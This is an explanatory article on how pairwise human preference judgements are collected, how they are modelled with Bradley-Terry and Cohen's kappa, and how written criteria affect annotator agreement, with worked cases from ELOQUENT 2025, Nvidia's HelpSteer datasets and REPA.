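# Stated criteria and variable human judgement in pairwise preference data for language models

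## What a pairwise judgement records and what it is used for

Pairwise preference data record which of two responses to the same prompt a person judged better. Companies use these records to train language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, and public leaderboards use them to rank models. Whoever collects the data has to decide how much to tell judges about what counts as better. They can provide written criteria or let each judge rely on their own sense of it.

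The difficulty arises even with an ordinary request. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) includes the prompt "List five ideas for how to regain enthusiasm for my career", made up to resemble what customers were sending to OpenAI's models. One model might return five numbered lines: swap a routine task for a new one, book a course, spend a day with another team, keep Friday afternoons for a project of your own, and set a date in three months to decide whether to stay. Another might open with a few sentences on how common it is to lose interest in work, then offer five ideas of a paragraph each, two of them about rest and talking to a friend.

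Someone who wants to start on Monday will probably choose the numbered list, while someone who is worn out may well choose the longer answer, and neither seems to have made a mistake. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe the same split over the word "helpful". One annotator (a person a project pays or asks to make such judgements) may take it to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and another actionable.

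A pairwise judgement records which of two answers an annotator preferred, but not why or how good that answer was. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023), in *The Empty Signifier Problem*, point out that an open question such as "which output do you prefer" loses people's reasons and may tempt them into shortcuts such as picking the longer text. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, separate the comparative verdict (this answer beats that one) from the absolute verdict (this answer is acceptable). In their model, a voter rejects both answers if even the better one falls below a personal threshold, and otherwise picks the better one. An interface with a "both are bad" button can record that rejection, but without the button, a voter may pick one answer while thinking that both are poor.

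### From a judgement to a trained model

Ouyang and colleagues describe the full process of training InstructGPT, a family of models that OpenAI built before ChatGPT, with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). About 40 contractors first wrote sample answers, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time, on these answers. The contractors then compared model outputs. To speed this up, each contractor ranked between four and nine responses to one prompt, and the researchers split each ranking into all its possible pairs, so four responses gave 6 pairs and nine gave 36.

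Each pair then entered the dataset as a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected one. The preference label is the final record of which response won. Here it comes from one person's ranking, but in other projects it combines several people's judgements. Thirty-six labels from one ranking are not independent opinions. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled the pairs and trained on them separately, the model overfit in a single pass, so they put all the pairs from each prompt in the same training step.

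The labels train a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a score. Ouyang and colleagues made theirs from a fine-tuned GPT-3 by removing the last layer, which produces words, and having the network output a number instead. Training raises the score of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. In the last stage, the language model writes responses to further prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to raise its scores. A penalty limits how far the language model moves from its starting point.

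The dataset for that last stage had 31,000 prompts and no human labels. If most annotators had chosen the numbered list, and similar lists in other comparisons, the reward model would tend to score lists highly on prompts that no annotator saw, and the language model would learn to write more lists.

A later method, direct preference optimization, does not use a separate reward model. *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues, 2023) explains that the method uses the language model itself to score responses. A response scores higher the more training has raised its probability relative to the model before tuning. The method uses the same preference labels and the same formula to connect them to scores.

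Ouyang and colleagues describe the resulting model as aligned with the preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and researchers, and do not claim that it is aligned with human values at large. They also acknowledge that the contractors did not write the customers' prompts and so had to infer what the customers wanted. For the career prompt, a contractor would have to guess whether the writer is bored or exhausted, and the better answer depends largely on which is true.

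### The Bradley-Terry model

A score is only useful for training if something connects it to people's choices. The usual connection is the Bradley-Terry model, which *AutoEval Done Right* (2024) traces to work by Zermelo in 1929 and by Bradley and Terry in 1952, and which chess and Go federations use to rank players. It turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-(r_A - r_B))}$$

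Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores of the two responses. If the numbered list scores 2 and the longer answer scores 1, the difference is 1 and the probability that an annotator prefers the list is $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or about 0.73. Equal scores give 0.50, and a difference of 2 gives 0.88. Only the difference matters, so scores of 102 and 101 would also give 0.73.

In training, the researchers have the choices and look for scores that make those choices probable. The penalty for each label is minus the logarithm of the probability the reward model gave to the actual choice. With the scores above, the penalty is 0.31 for a label in favour of the list and 1.31 for a label in favour of the longer answer. Labels that go against the current scores therefore change them most, whether they come from a careful annotator with an unusual view or from somebody who clicked the wrong button.

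Leaderboards use the same formula but score models instead of single responses. The best-known case is Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a public website where a visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for one, for a tie or for "both are bad". Unlike OpenAI's contractors, these judges write the prompts themselves. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, chose comparisons over marks out of ten because they saw no practical way to hold so many people to one grading rubric. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast before the site reveals the models' names count towards the ranking. LMArena, the company that runs the site, has also published its ranking code as *Arena-Rank*, so anyone can fit the Bradley-Terry model to the votes it releases.

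The resulting gaps can be very small. In early September, *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly table from the Chinese technology site IT之家, ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 first with 1507 points (±5, from 27,189 votes) and Claude Opus 4.6 second with 1505 (±4, from 72,099 votes). IT之家 treats gaps within the margin of error as ties. If the points follow the chess convention, in which 400 points correspond to odds of ten to one, a 2-point lead means that voters with a clear preference would choose the leader 50.3% of the time. Kimi K3, in twelfth place with 1489 points, would win about 47 of every 100 decisive votes against the leader. Detecting differences of this size takes tens of thousands of votes, and the differences are nearly useless for predicting what one person will prefer on one prompt.

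Votes can also be used to train a reward model whose output replaces human votes. Arena has trained one on millions of human comparisons and uses it to give new models a provisional score before enough people have voted on them. The reward model scores both responses, and the difference becomes a fractional vote, say 0.73 for one model and 0.27 for the other. Arena lists ambiguous human labels as one of the problems it had to deal with. For instance, a tie may mean two strong answers or two weak ones.

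The Bradley-Terry model assumes that every response has a place on one scale of quality shared by all judges, and that judges go against this scale only by chance, more often when the scores are close. Because there is only one scale, the gaps between scores add up. If people prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time, the model implies that they prefer A to C 88% of the time. It cannot represent a group with these preferences in which a majority also prefers C to A.

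Dumoulin and colleagues identify this with the Luce choice rule from psychology, under which a person picks each option with a probability proportional to that option's fixed weight. They call it a reasonable hypothesis and say that whether annotators behave this way is an empirical question. The career prompt gives a reason for doubt, because a probability of 0.50 fits a crowd with little preference and a crowd split into two camps with strong preferences equally well.

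The error margins on a leaderboard are not evidence that the voters share a scale. Chiang and colleagues compute their margins with a method that stays valid even if the Bradley-Terry assumptions are false. This is good statistical practice, but it means that a narrow margin shows only that there were many votes.

Adding terms for other features of the responses relaxes the formula a little. Arena did this for length and style in August 2024, to remove from each model's score what it had gained by writing long, heavily formatted answers, and several models changed rank. The adjusted formula still puts all the remaining differences between models on a single scale.

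### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

A project can check whether annotators share a standard by giving two of them the same pairs. The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of pairs on which they make the same choice. If two annotators judge 100 pairs and agree on 70 of them, their raw agreement is 0.70.

Part of that would have come about anyway. Two people who tossed coins would both choose A on about 25 pairs and both choose B on about 25, and so would agree on 50 without reading a word. Cohen's kappa measures how far the annotators got beyond that point, as a share of the distance they could have covered:

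$$\kappa = \frac{0.70 - 0.50}{1 - 0.50} = 0.40$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Chance agreement depends on how often each annotator chooses A. If both had chosen A on 80 of the 100 pairs, perhaps because A was usually the longer answer, they would agree by chance on 68% of pairs (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), and the same raw agreement of 0.70 would give a kappa of only 0.06. Fleiss' kappa is a related measure for groups of more than two annotators.

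Published agreement figures are often not corrected for chance, so the correction matters when reading them. Ouyang and colleagues report that their contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time and call this quite high. If chance agreement was 50%, as it would be for a forced choice between two responses in random order, this gives a kappa of about 0.45.

### Prescriptive and descriptive annotation

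Kappa measures how much two people differ, but the 30 pairs on which they differ still need an interpretation. According to Ghafouri and colleagues, the standard RLHF pipeline is built on the assumptions that each person has a preference, that the task captures it, and that combining people's answers recovers the true signal where they disagree. Under these assumptions, the 30 pairs are noise. They may instead be the most informative part of the data, depending on what the designer wanted to collect.

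Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, call the two aims prescriptive and descriptive annotation. In prescriptive annotation, annotators apply the one view set out in the guidelines, whatever they think themselves. In descriptive annotation, annotators report their own views, and the designer keeps the differences between them as data. Their main example is hate speech, on which they also ran an experiment. A social media company that wants a model to enforce its content policy needs prescriptive labels, while a researcher who wants to know how different people perceive hateful posts needs descriptive ones. Röttger and colleagues regard neither approach as better in general. They criticise datasets whose designers never chose between the two, because these datasets neither apply one view consistently nor record many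 views in an interpretable form.

Under the prescriptive aim, the guidelines determine the right answer for each pair. If two annotators disagree, either at least one has misapplied the guidelines, or the guidelines are unclear or don't cover the case. Either way, there is something to fix, so inter-annotator agreement is a rough measure of data quality. Suppose the guidelines for the career prompt define the better answer as the one with more steps the user could take this week. An annotator who picks the longer answer because it is kinder has then made an error, even if the preference is sensible.

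Under the descriptive aim, the same choice shows that some people value kindness over concrete steps in a case like this. Low agreement then shows that the question is subjective and does not count against the annotators or the dataset. Replacing their answers with a majority label would discard what the designer set out to collect. However, mistakes become hard to spot because there is no right answer to check against, and a careless click looks the same as a minority opinion. Röttger and colleagues acknowledge this problem.

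Kirk and colleagues applied the distinction to preference data for language models and added a second choice for the designer, between asking about something broad, such as which output is better, and asking about a named criterion, such as honesty. The two choices are independent, so a project can ask the broad question and still be prescriptive if its guidelines explain at length what makes a summary good. Designers do not always keep to one aim. Kirk and colleagues quote an early OpenAI paper by Ziegler and colleagues that, on a single page, calls the evaluation of summaries subjective and also describes disagreement as "noise" that more labels might average out. Arena is also a mixed case, because its voters follow no guidelines and report their own preferences, as in the descriptive approach, but its leaderboard merges the votes into one score per model.

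Some disagreements fit neither description well. If one annotator reads "helpful" as actionable and another reads it as supportive, they have answered different questions and might agree on each one. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that the question should be fixed in such cases, and that treating the labels as a difference in values would be a misreading. Asking both annotators again would not reveal the problem, because each could keep giving the same answer.

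## A worked case: 1,242 pairs judged on five criteria

One way to keep annotators from answering different questions is to divide "better" into named criteria and ask about each one. The organisers of the Preference Prediction task did this in 2025. The task was a competition in the ELOQUENT lab at CLEF, a conference on evaluating language and search systems, and entrants built programs to predict which of two responses a person had preferred. *Overview of the Preference Prediction Task at the ELOQUENT 2025 lab* (Mikhailov, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) gives the main figures. Zoia Butenko, who led the annotation as a researcher at the University of Oslo, describes how it went in *Modeling human preference*, on the website of Toloka, a company that sells data annotation. The pairs later became the English part of a seven-language benchmark, which *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues,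 2026) documents more fully.

### Prompts, responses and annotators

The dataset starts from 125 prompts, 25 from each of five sources. Four of the sources are collections of chat requests (Anthropic's helpfulness data, Koala, OpenAssistant and Vicuna), and the fifth is a set of CNN and Daily Mail articles to summarise. The researchers chose the chat prompts by hand and favoured those whose responses people can judge without specialist knowledge. Examples include how polar bears stay warm in winter and how to comfort a friend whose dog has just died.

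Five language models each answered every prompt, giving ten pairs of answers per prompt and 1,250 pairs in total. Annotators rejected eight, leaving 1,242. In the overview, Mikhailov and colleagues write of six models but list five. The pair count fits five, since six models would have produced 15 pairs per prompt. The overview also lists GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while *PRIMEAPE* lists the older GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus.

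Fifteen annotators did the judging, all native English speakers with experience of this kind of work, under a team leader with a background in computational linguistics. Each annotator first completed five training tasks and received detailed feedback on every one. After that they worked alone, with occasional checks and corrections. For each pair, they answered five questions:

- Relevance: which response better follows the prompt and completes the request?
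- Naturalness: which is more human-like?
- Truthfulness: which is more truthful?
- Safety: which is less harmful?
- Overall quality: which is best overall?

Annotators had to treat the questions as independent and justify each answer in two or three sentences. According to Butenko, each pair took 10 to 15 minutes, and annotators were allowed at most 30 a day because some did far more tasks than others and might have biased the data.

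The possible answers were "A is better", "B is better", "both are good" and "both are bad". Butenko lists a fifth, "I don't know". The annotation form in *PRIMEAPE* also has an "I am not sure" button, but it has a single "tie" option instead of the two "both" options. Only the four main labels appear in the competition data, so any pair with an unsure answer to any question must have been dropped or relabelled.

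The ELOQUENT Lab task page has one complete record, for the prompt "What is the capital of Australia?" Response A is a single sentence naming Canberra. Response B also names Canberra, then adds its location, its architects, its museums and the fact that Sydney is larger. The annotator preferred A on every criterion except safety, where both were good. In the written reasons, the annotator held B's length against it three times, judging B less relevant because the details went beyond the question, less natural because a direct question calls for a direct answer, and worse overall because A was concise. The annotator answered the questions separately, but with much the same consideration in mind each time.

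The truthfulness label in this record is doubtful. The annotator marked B down for giving the wrong year for Canberra's selection, but B gives 1908, which is when the Australian parliament chose the Canberra district (the city was named in 1913). Butenko describes truthfulness as objective because annotators had to check claims and provide sources. Even if the question has a correct answer, the label depends on how well one person checked it. The problem can be spotted here only because the annotator's reason was written down.

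### Revising the guidelines

The guidelines defined each criterion in detail, with signs to look for and things to avoid. Naturalness was still difficult because current models write so much like people. Butenko recalls the team asking how to distinguish "human-like" from "too human-like". In response, the team told annotators to look for phrases that sound like AI, such as "Certainly! Here's…".

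This probably made the labels more uniform, since two people can both spot a stock phrase even if they have different ideas of good prose. But it also moved the criterion away from what it was meant to capture. A response can avoid every stock phrase and still be stiff, and one that opens with "Certainly!" may otherwise read well. If annotators had already started before the change, early and late labels would also follow different rules.

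The team also debated what counts as offensive or dangerous, but these discussions did not end in a new rule. Butenko writes that hearing her colleagues' views left her less sure of what she wanted from a response. She found "too many valid points of view" and came to think that no "objective" guidelines could fit everyone. Her opinion carries some weight because she had tried to write such guidelines, but she does not report how often annotators disagreed or on what. Her account also appears on the site of a company whose business depends on demand for human judgement.

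In practice, the project combined the prescriptive and descriptive approaches. The definitions, training feedback and corrections pushed annotators to interpret the first four criteria the same way. Butenko described overall quality as almost entirely subjective, and annotators decided for themselves what mattered most.

The guidelines also told annotators to reject a pair if it needed specialist knowledge, if checking the facts would take more than 15 minutes, if the prompt was unclear, if they did not feel confident, or if either model had refused to answer. Annotators rejected only eight English pairs, so the choice of easy prompts must have already excluded most unsuitable pairs. Together, these filters left few pairs in which one response was dangerous or wrong in a way that is hard to detect. In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov and colleagues therefore warn against treating the data as a comprehensive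 safety test.

Butenko argued for separate criteria on the grounds that they expose trade-offs, such as when a response is safe but not very relevant because it avoids a disturbing topic. Refusals would have been the clearest examples. Across all seven languages, annotators preferred different responses on different criteria in 225 of 2,205 pairs (10.2%).

### Whether objective criteria are easier to predict

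The top-ranked entry, from the Colombian team VerbaNexAI, predicted the annotators' labels for 94.15% of pairs on safety and 75.16% on truthfulness, but only 45.91% on relevance, 39.42% on overall quality and 30.29% on naturalness. Guessing at random among the four labels would give 25%. These scores suggest that objective criteria are easier to predict than matters of taste. *Prediction of Human Preferences and Explanation Generation with LLM* (Almanza-Gonzalez, Serrano and colleagues, 2025), the team's paper on its system, cites the two high scores as evidence that the system handles facts and harmful content well.

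The label counts suggest a more ordinary explanation. The table below lists the scores alongside the share of English pairs that annotators called a tie ("both are good" or "both are bad"). The baseline is a simple system that the organisers provided for comparison.

| Criterion | Ties among the labels | VerbaNexAI | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 96.0% | 94.15% | 17.95% |
| Truthfulness | 85.7% | 75.16% | 17.95% |
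| Relevance | 52.4% | 45.91% | 33.81% |
| Naturalness | 46.5% | 30.29% | 29.17% |
| Overall quality | 13.8% | 39.42% | 49.60% |

Nearly all the safety ties were probably "both are good". *Predicting Human Preferences using a Multi-head BERT Classifier* (Andresen, Hyrve and Løvaas, 2025) reports that, of the 99 labelled pairs entrants received for development, 97.0% were "both good" on safety and none were "both bad". A program that always answered "both are good" without reading the responses would therefore score about 96% on safety and not much below 85.7% on truthfulness, beating the winning system on both. Its average over the five criteria would be at most 58.9%, and probably a few points lower because some ties were "both are bad". The winner averaged 56.99%.

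These comparisons are slightly rough because the label counts and the scores do not cover exactly the same pairs. Andresen and colleagues count 1,248 test pairs and another 99 for development, a total of 1,347 rather than 1,242, and the published percentages fit a test set of 1,248. A discrepancy of this size could reverse the two-point gap on safety but is very unlikely to reverse the ten-point gap on truthfulness.

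For each new pair, the VerbaNexAI system searched the development pairs for similar ones and put summaries of them in the prompt of a small Llama model. Almost every pair it could find was labelled "both good" for safety, so the model could have scored well on that criterion just by repeating the label. A much larger Llama model did better in the team's own development tests, with an accuracy of 73.33%, but always choosing the most common label for each criterion would score 71.7% on average across the 99 development pairs.

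Andresen and colleagues were more suspicious of their own results. They had trained a small classifier, saw that many of its scores were close to the share of the most common label, and worried that it had learned little else. On naturalness they had found no suitable training data and had simply marked every training example "A". By their account, the classifier scored 31.09% on naturalness in the test, slightly more than the winner. (The overview has 44.39% for this team, whose entry arrived after the deadline, so the figures may come from different runs.)

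The baseline had the opposite problem, calling far too few ties. It scored 17.95% on safety and truthfulness, which is worse than random guessing. Andresen and colleagues got about 9% on both criteria when they ran it on the development pairs, and they suggest that the model tends to pick A or B even when it should call a tie. Gunti and Rorissa (2025), in *Evaluating the Performance of the Finetuned Quantized Llama 3*, also found it below chance, at 13.13% on safety and 11.11% on truthfulness. The baseline must have called some ties, because a program that never did could score no more than about 4% on safety.

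The same tendency helped the baseline on overall quality, where ties were rare. The baseline scored 49.60%, higher than any entrant. Gunti and Rorissa conclude that the baseline is better at holistic judgement than at individual criteria. The development labels give little support to this conclusion, because always answering "A" on overall quality would have matched 56.6% of them.

The sources disagree on which model served as the baseline. The overview names Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Butenko names GPT-4.1-nano, but they give identical scores. Llama is more likely, because both teams of entrants describe the baseline as a Llama 3.1 model and saw the same pattern when they ran it.

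A fairer test would give judges no credit for answering "tie" just because ties are common. In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov and colleagues used macro-F1 to score twelve LLM judges, language models that stand in for human annotators, and averaged the scores over the seven languages. Macro-F1 measures how well a judge finds each of the three labels (A, B and tie) and gives the three results equal weight. The best judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 58.5 out of 100 on relevance, 53.2 on truthfulness, 49.1 on overall quality, 46.1 on safety and 40.2 on naturalness. Always answering "tie" on safety scores 39.4, and only four of the twelve judges did better.

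Safety's large lead disappears once the measure stops rewarding the most common label. This judge still scores somewhat higher on truthfulness than on overall quality, and naturalness remains the hardest criterion. Only about 50 of the English pairs have a preferred response on safety, and about 180 on truthfulness, so a few unusual prompts could change these scores.

### What one annotator per pair cannot show

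Fifteen people who completed 87 tasks each would have made about 1,305 judgements, barely more than one for each of the 1,242 pairs. *PRIMEAPE* confirms that a single annotator labelled each pair, and that for English the annotation lead then reviewed the result. Mikhailov and colleagues acknowledge that inter-annotator agreement therefore cannot be measured. The review can catch mistakes, but it does not replace a second judgement, because the reviewer has already seen the first annotator's answer and reasons.

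A score of 30% on naturalness is hard to interpret without a figure for agreement between annotators. A program at 40% would be almost as good a predictor as another person if two annotators would have given the same label on only 45% of pairs, but poor if they would have agreed on 90%. The later tests are hard to interpret for the same reason. On naturalness, the five best LLM judges agreed with one another at a kappa of 0.47 but with the human labels at only 0.24. The models may share a preference that people do not, or each annotator may have had their own idea of what sounds human. A second set of human labels would help to distinguish these explanations.

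Results from the other six languages hint that annotators' personal ideas mattered. The team translated 20 of the English prompts into each language and asked annotators to apply the same criteria. The answers came from the same five models in all six languages, most of them newer than the models used for English. Annotators called naturalness a tie in 95.1% of the French pairs, 12.8% of the Spanish pairs and 2.5% of the Hindi pairs. They also rejected 114 of the 200 Spanish pairs and 97 of the 200 French ones, but none in Hindi, Urdu or Yoruba.

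The gap between 95% and 13% looks more like different habits in calling a tie than a difference between languages, because 15 annotators covered seven languages and most languages can have had only a few. Models may well be more evenly matched in some languages than in others, but Mikhailov and colleagues caution against attributing the differences to language alone. English annotators may also have had different habits in calling ties. Each of them judged different pairs, so nobody could tell whether an annotator with many ties had been lenient or had received similar responses.

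Annotators also chose the first response more often, for reasons that are unclear. Across the seven languages, excluding ties, they chose A over B in 58% to 64% of judgements on every criterion except safety. With about 1,900 decided pairs on overall quality, this difference is far too large to be chance if the order was random. The stronger models may have appeared first more often, or annotators may have favoured the answer they read first. Showing some pairs to a second person in reverse order would have made it much easier to tell these explanations apart.

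The written reasons make up for some of this. In a later check of 75 reasons in three languages, readers who saw neither the prompt nor the responses correctly inferred the annotator's label from the reason 99% of the time. This rules out many careless clicks, because someone who clicked the wrong label would have written a reason that supported a different one. It does not show that another annotator would have chosen the same label, and the Canberra example is a case where the reason matches the label but this doubt remains.

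Judging 200 of the pairs a second time would have been affordable. The average task took 12 minutes, so the work would have taken 40 hours. That would have cost $600 at the $15 an hour reported in the overview, or $1,000 at the $25 an hour that *PRIMEAPE* reports for the whole multilingual project.

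## Writing criteria and guidelines, and how much agreement they produce

The ELOQUENT annotators worked with definitions, training and corrections. Other projects have given annotators anything from one open question to many pages of rules. Some designers ask only which response is better and let annotators decide what "better" means. Stricter designers define it in a sentence or two, or name several criteria and describe what each score means. The strictest also specify which criterion takes priority when two conflict and how to handle a tie.

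In 2022, Anthropic published more than 160,000 comparisons of helpfulness and harmlessness. It largely left its crowd workers to decide for themselves what the two words meant. Later researchers have criticised the data as noisy. In *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) point out that models trained on data such as the helpfulness comparisons do not exceed 70% accuracy on held-out pairs from the same collection, which they take as a sign of unchecked errors.

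Another possible explanation is that workers prefer different responses. If seven in ten workers would choose one response in a typical pair and three in ten the other, no model could predict an individual worker's choice more than 70% of the time, even if nobody had made a mistake. With instructions this loose, the labels alone cannot show which explanation is right.

### The same posts under three sets of instructions

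The clearest evidence that instructions change agreement comes from the hate speech experiment by Röttger and colleagues. They recruited 60 people in the UK through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and randomly assigned them to three groups of 20. Everyone labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not, in the same order.

The first group answered whether they personally felt that a post was hateful, and had to disregard what other people might think. The second group answered whether the post met the criteria for hate speech. They had to set their own feelings aside and could open detailed guidelines. The third group answered the same question as the second, but instead of the guidelines they got a short definition, which said that a post is hate speech if it is abusive and targets either a protected group or people for belonging to one.

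Raw agreement was 73.9% among people who gave their own opinion (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.20), 72.5% among those with the short definition (0.15) and 93.7% among those with the guidelines (0.78). Chance agreement, calculated from the published figures, was 67%, 68% and 71%, so all three groups must have divided the posts in similar proportions. The higher agreement with the guidelines is therefore not a side effect of one group using one label much more often.

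The short definition did not improve agreement. It does not specify what counts as abuse or which groups are protected. The people who received it did not differ systematically from the first group in which posts they disagreed on, and Röttger and colleagues infer that they relied on their own views. Defining "helpful" in a single line would probably not improve agreement in a preference project either.

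This experiment concerned hate speech, not model responses, and its design favoured a large effect. Röttger and colleagues used only posts on which three earlier annotators had split two to one, so the guidelines had more disagreement to remove. They also put ten men and ten women in each group because they expected the mix to increase disagreement. Rules are also easier to write for a yes-or-no question about 140 characters of text than for a comparison of two long answers to anything a user might ask. Detailed guidelines probably raise agreement on model responses too, but there is no reason to expect a kappa of 0.78.

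### From HelpSteer to HelpSteer3-Preference

Nvidia, the chip maker, has published long extracts from the instructions behind its HelpSteer datasets, so it is possible to see how one set of criteria changed over several versions. In the first HelpSteer (2023), one annotator rated each response on five attributes. Nvidia kept the five attributes for HelpSteer2 (2024) but had at least three people rate each response, from a pool of about 1,000 annotators in the US. The scores run from 0 to 4:

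- Helpfulness: how useful the response is overall, judged by the spirit of the request.
- Correctness: whether the response is free of errors and covers everything the prompt asked for.
- Coherence: whether it is clear and consistent with itself.
- Complexity: whether a child could follow the language or only an expert could.
- Verbosity: how long the response is, given what the prompt called for.

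The last two describe a response rather than rate its quality. A score of 4 for verbosity means that the response is long for its purpose, which may be good or bad.

Good definitions alone did not make the first HelpSteer dataset useful. Wang and colleagues trained the same Llama model on several datasets and tested each version on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs of responses in which one counts as better. The version trained on the first HelpSteer chose the better response 66.1% of the time, compared with 73.9% for the version trained on Anthropic's loosely defined comparisons and 88.8% for the version trained on HelpSteer2. HelpSteer2 took most of its guidelines from the first HelpSteer, so the improvement must have come largely from other changes, such as more annotators per response, more checking and better responses to rate.

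Some guidelines had to be clarified during the work because annotators needed to know whether a response that contradicts an earlier turn of the conversation is incoherent, and how to rate helpfulness when the request is unclear. Other rules covered specific situations. If a task needs internet access that the model lacks, a response that says so should score higher than one that makes something up. If a user addresses the model as ChatGPT, annotators should ignore whether it plays along.

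Annotators can also learn things from the published examples that are not in the definitions. In one example, the user supplies a paragraph about a drum and bass band and asks whether it contains religious comments, yes or no. The answer "No" gets 4 for helpfulness, while a full sentence stating that there are none gets 3, although both get full marks for correctness. An annotator would learn from this example that Nvidia prefers the shortest answer that meets the request, at least when the user asks for a yes or no.

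While rating the HelpSteer2 responses, the annotators also chose the better one in each pair. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) released these choices, and the rules for making them, in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. Annotators had to prioritise following the prompt's instructions, then factual correctness, then formatting, then clarity. They could not call a tie, and if two responses seemed otherwise equal, they had to choose the shorter one.

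Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) published the most recent version in *HelpSteer3-Preference*. More than 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions used it to compare 40,476 pairs. Overall helpfulness now has the highest priority, followed by correctness, coherence, verbosity and complexity. Helpfulness also largely determines the strength of the preference. "Much better", for example, requires a gap of at least two points between the two helpfulness scores.

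Much of the new text is about what annotators should disregard. They should usually ignore length and complexity, because good responses can be short or long, but should penalise padding under coherence and missing information under correctness. They should overlook small typos unless the responses are otherwise equal. They should also weigh the effect of mistakes rather than count them. In Nvidia's example, a user asks who won the Euro 2024 football tournament. One response names the right winner but gets the date and the city wrong, while the other gets those right but names the wrong winner. The first response is better, even though it has two errors and the other has one.

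A few rules settle questions on which sensible people could disagree. If a user writes in Chinese and the model replies in English, annotators take two points off, on the assumption that the user is fluent in English. They take four points off if the reply is in Japanese. Annotators must also skip any prompt that asks for medical, legal or financial advice or for unsafe content, including a question about what to do when feeling depressed. As in the ELOQUENT project, the rules exclude many of the cases where people's values would matter most.

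Even guidelines of this length leave room for judgement. HelpSteer2-Preference has a worked example for each strength of preference, and "better" is meant for cases where one response is clearly ahead. The example for "better" compares two short, very similar paragraphs on renewable energy. The sample explanation calls the first one better but later softens this to "One could consider @Response 1 the better response", which is too tentative for a clear case.

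Companies may also apply the same guidelines differently. For HelpSteer3-Preference, Scale AI supplied the annotators for general, science and coding prompts, and Translated supplied those for prompts in other languages. Scale AI's annotators mostly called one response "better", while judgements from Translated clustered around "slightly better" and even splits. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained people to give firmer verdicts, or that the multilingual prompts were easier because they came from an older collection. Neither explanation is enough by itself, because Scale AI also supplied the annotators for HelpSteer2-Preference, whose judgements cluster around the middle, and the coding prompts came from the same older collection as the multilingual ones.

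### Whether objective criteria produce more agreement

HelpSteer2 does not show more agreement about whether a response is correct than about whether it is helpful, though such a difference seems natural to expect. It measures agreement with a weighted form of Cohen's kappa that squares the gap between two scores, so a difference of four points counts sixteen times as much as a difference of one.

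| Attribute | Kappa, first annotations | Kappa, final dataset | Standard deviation of scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.465 | 0.791 | 1.27 |
| Correctness | 0.472 | 0.793 | 1.27 |
| Verbosity | 0.342 | 0.548 | 0.76 |
| Coherence | 0.169 | 0.428 | 0.65 |
| Complexity | 0.293 | 0.427 | 0.70 |

Annotators agreed on helpfulness almost exactly as much as on correctness, both at the start and at the end. One reason may be that they were judging nearly the same thing, since the two scores have a correlation of 0.94 in the final data. When nearly every response is well written, its helpfulness depends largely on whether it is correct.

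The low figures for the other three attributes are easy to misread. They seem to show that people had very different ideas of coherence, but the last column suggests another cause. The average coherence score was 3.64 out of 4, so most responses were near the top of the scale, and kappa falls when there is little variation to agree about. The weighted version can be written as

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\text{average squared gap between two annotators}}{\text{average squared gap expected by chance}}$$

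The squared gap expected by chance is about twice the square of the standard deviation. For helpfulness that is 3.2, so a kappa of 0.791 implies an actual squared gap of about 0.67. For coherence the chance gap is only 0.84 and the actual gap about 0.48. The published standard deviations probably describe averages over several annotators, which vary less than individual scores, and correcting for this brings both actual gaps to roughly 0.8. Either way, annotators were no further apart on coherence than on helpfulness. If more of the responses had been muddled, the kappa for coherence would probably have been much higher.

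The rise from the second column to the third reflects filtering as well as clearer guidelines. Nvidia kept only the three ratings in closest agreement, removed annotators it did not trust and dropped the most disputed responses. In the same project's preference data, kappa was 0.489 before any such filtering and 0.843 after it, which suggests that clearer wording was not the main cause of the rise. For HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues report a kappa of 0.890, also after filtering.

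Russian data give a similar picture with different criteria. Pugachev, Fenogenova and colleagues (2025), in *REPA*, asked three native speakers to compare pairs of responses to 1,003 prompts on ten types of error, and then to say which response was better overall. The rule for the error types was strict: a response with at least one error of a given type had performed badly on it, however many errors there were. For the overall choice there was no rule, and annotators were told to rely on their own preferences. The table gives the share of pairs on which at least two of the three chose the same label. (The figure for following the request is not available.)

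| Question | At least two of three agree |
|---|---|
| Harmfulness, contradiction, refusal | 100% each |
| Sudden interruption | 98.9% |
| Repetition | 96.5% |
| Fluency | 96.2% |
| Switching between languages | 95.6% |
| Relevance | 90.4% |
| Factuality | 89.3% |
| Overall preference | 89.0% |

Pugachev and colleagues state that this consistency reaches 95% or more across all the questions, which is true of the average but not of the last three rows. Majorities are also likely by chance. Three people choosing at random among the four possible labels (A, B, both good, both bad) would produce a majority on 62.5% of pairs. Annotators can also disagree often and still produce a majority on most pairs. If all the overall majorities had been two against one, any two annotators would have agreed only 30% of the time, compared with 89% if all had been unanimous.

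The perfect scores at the top are not strong evidence of a shared standard. Harmful answers, contradictions and refusals are probably rare, so "both are good" would nearly always be the right label. Three people who each chose it 95% of the time without reading the answers would produce a majority on more than 99% of pairs. The safety labels in the ELOQUENT data have the same problem.

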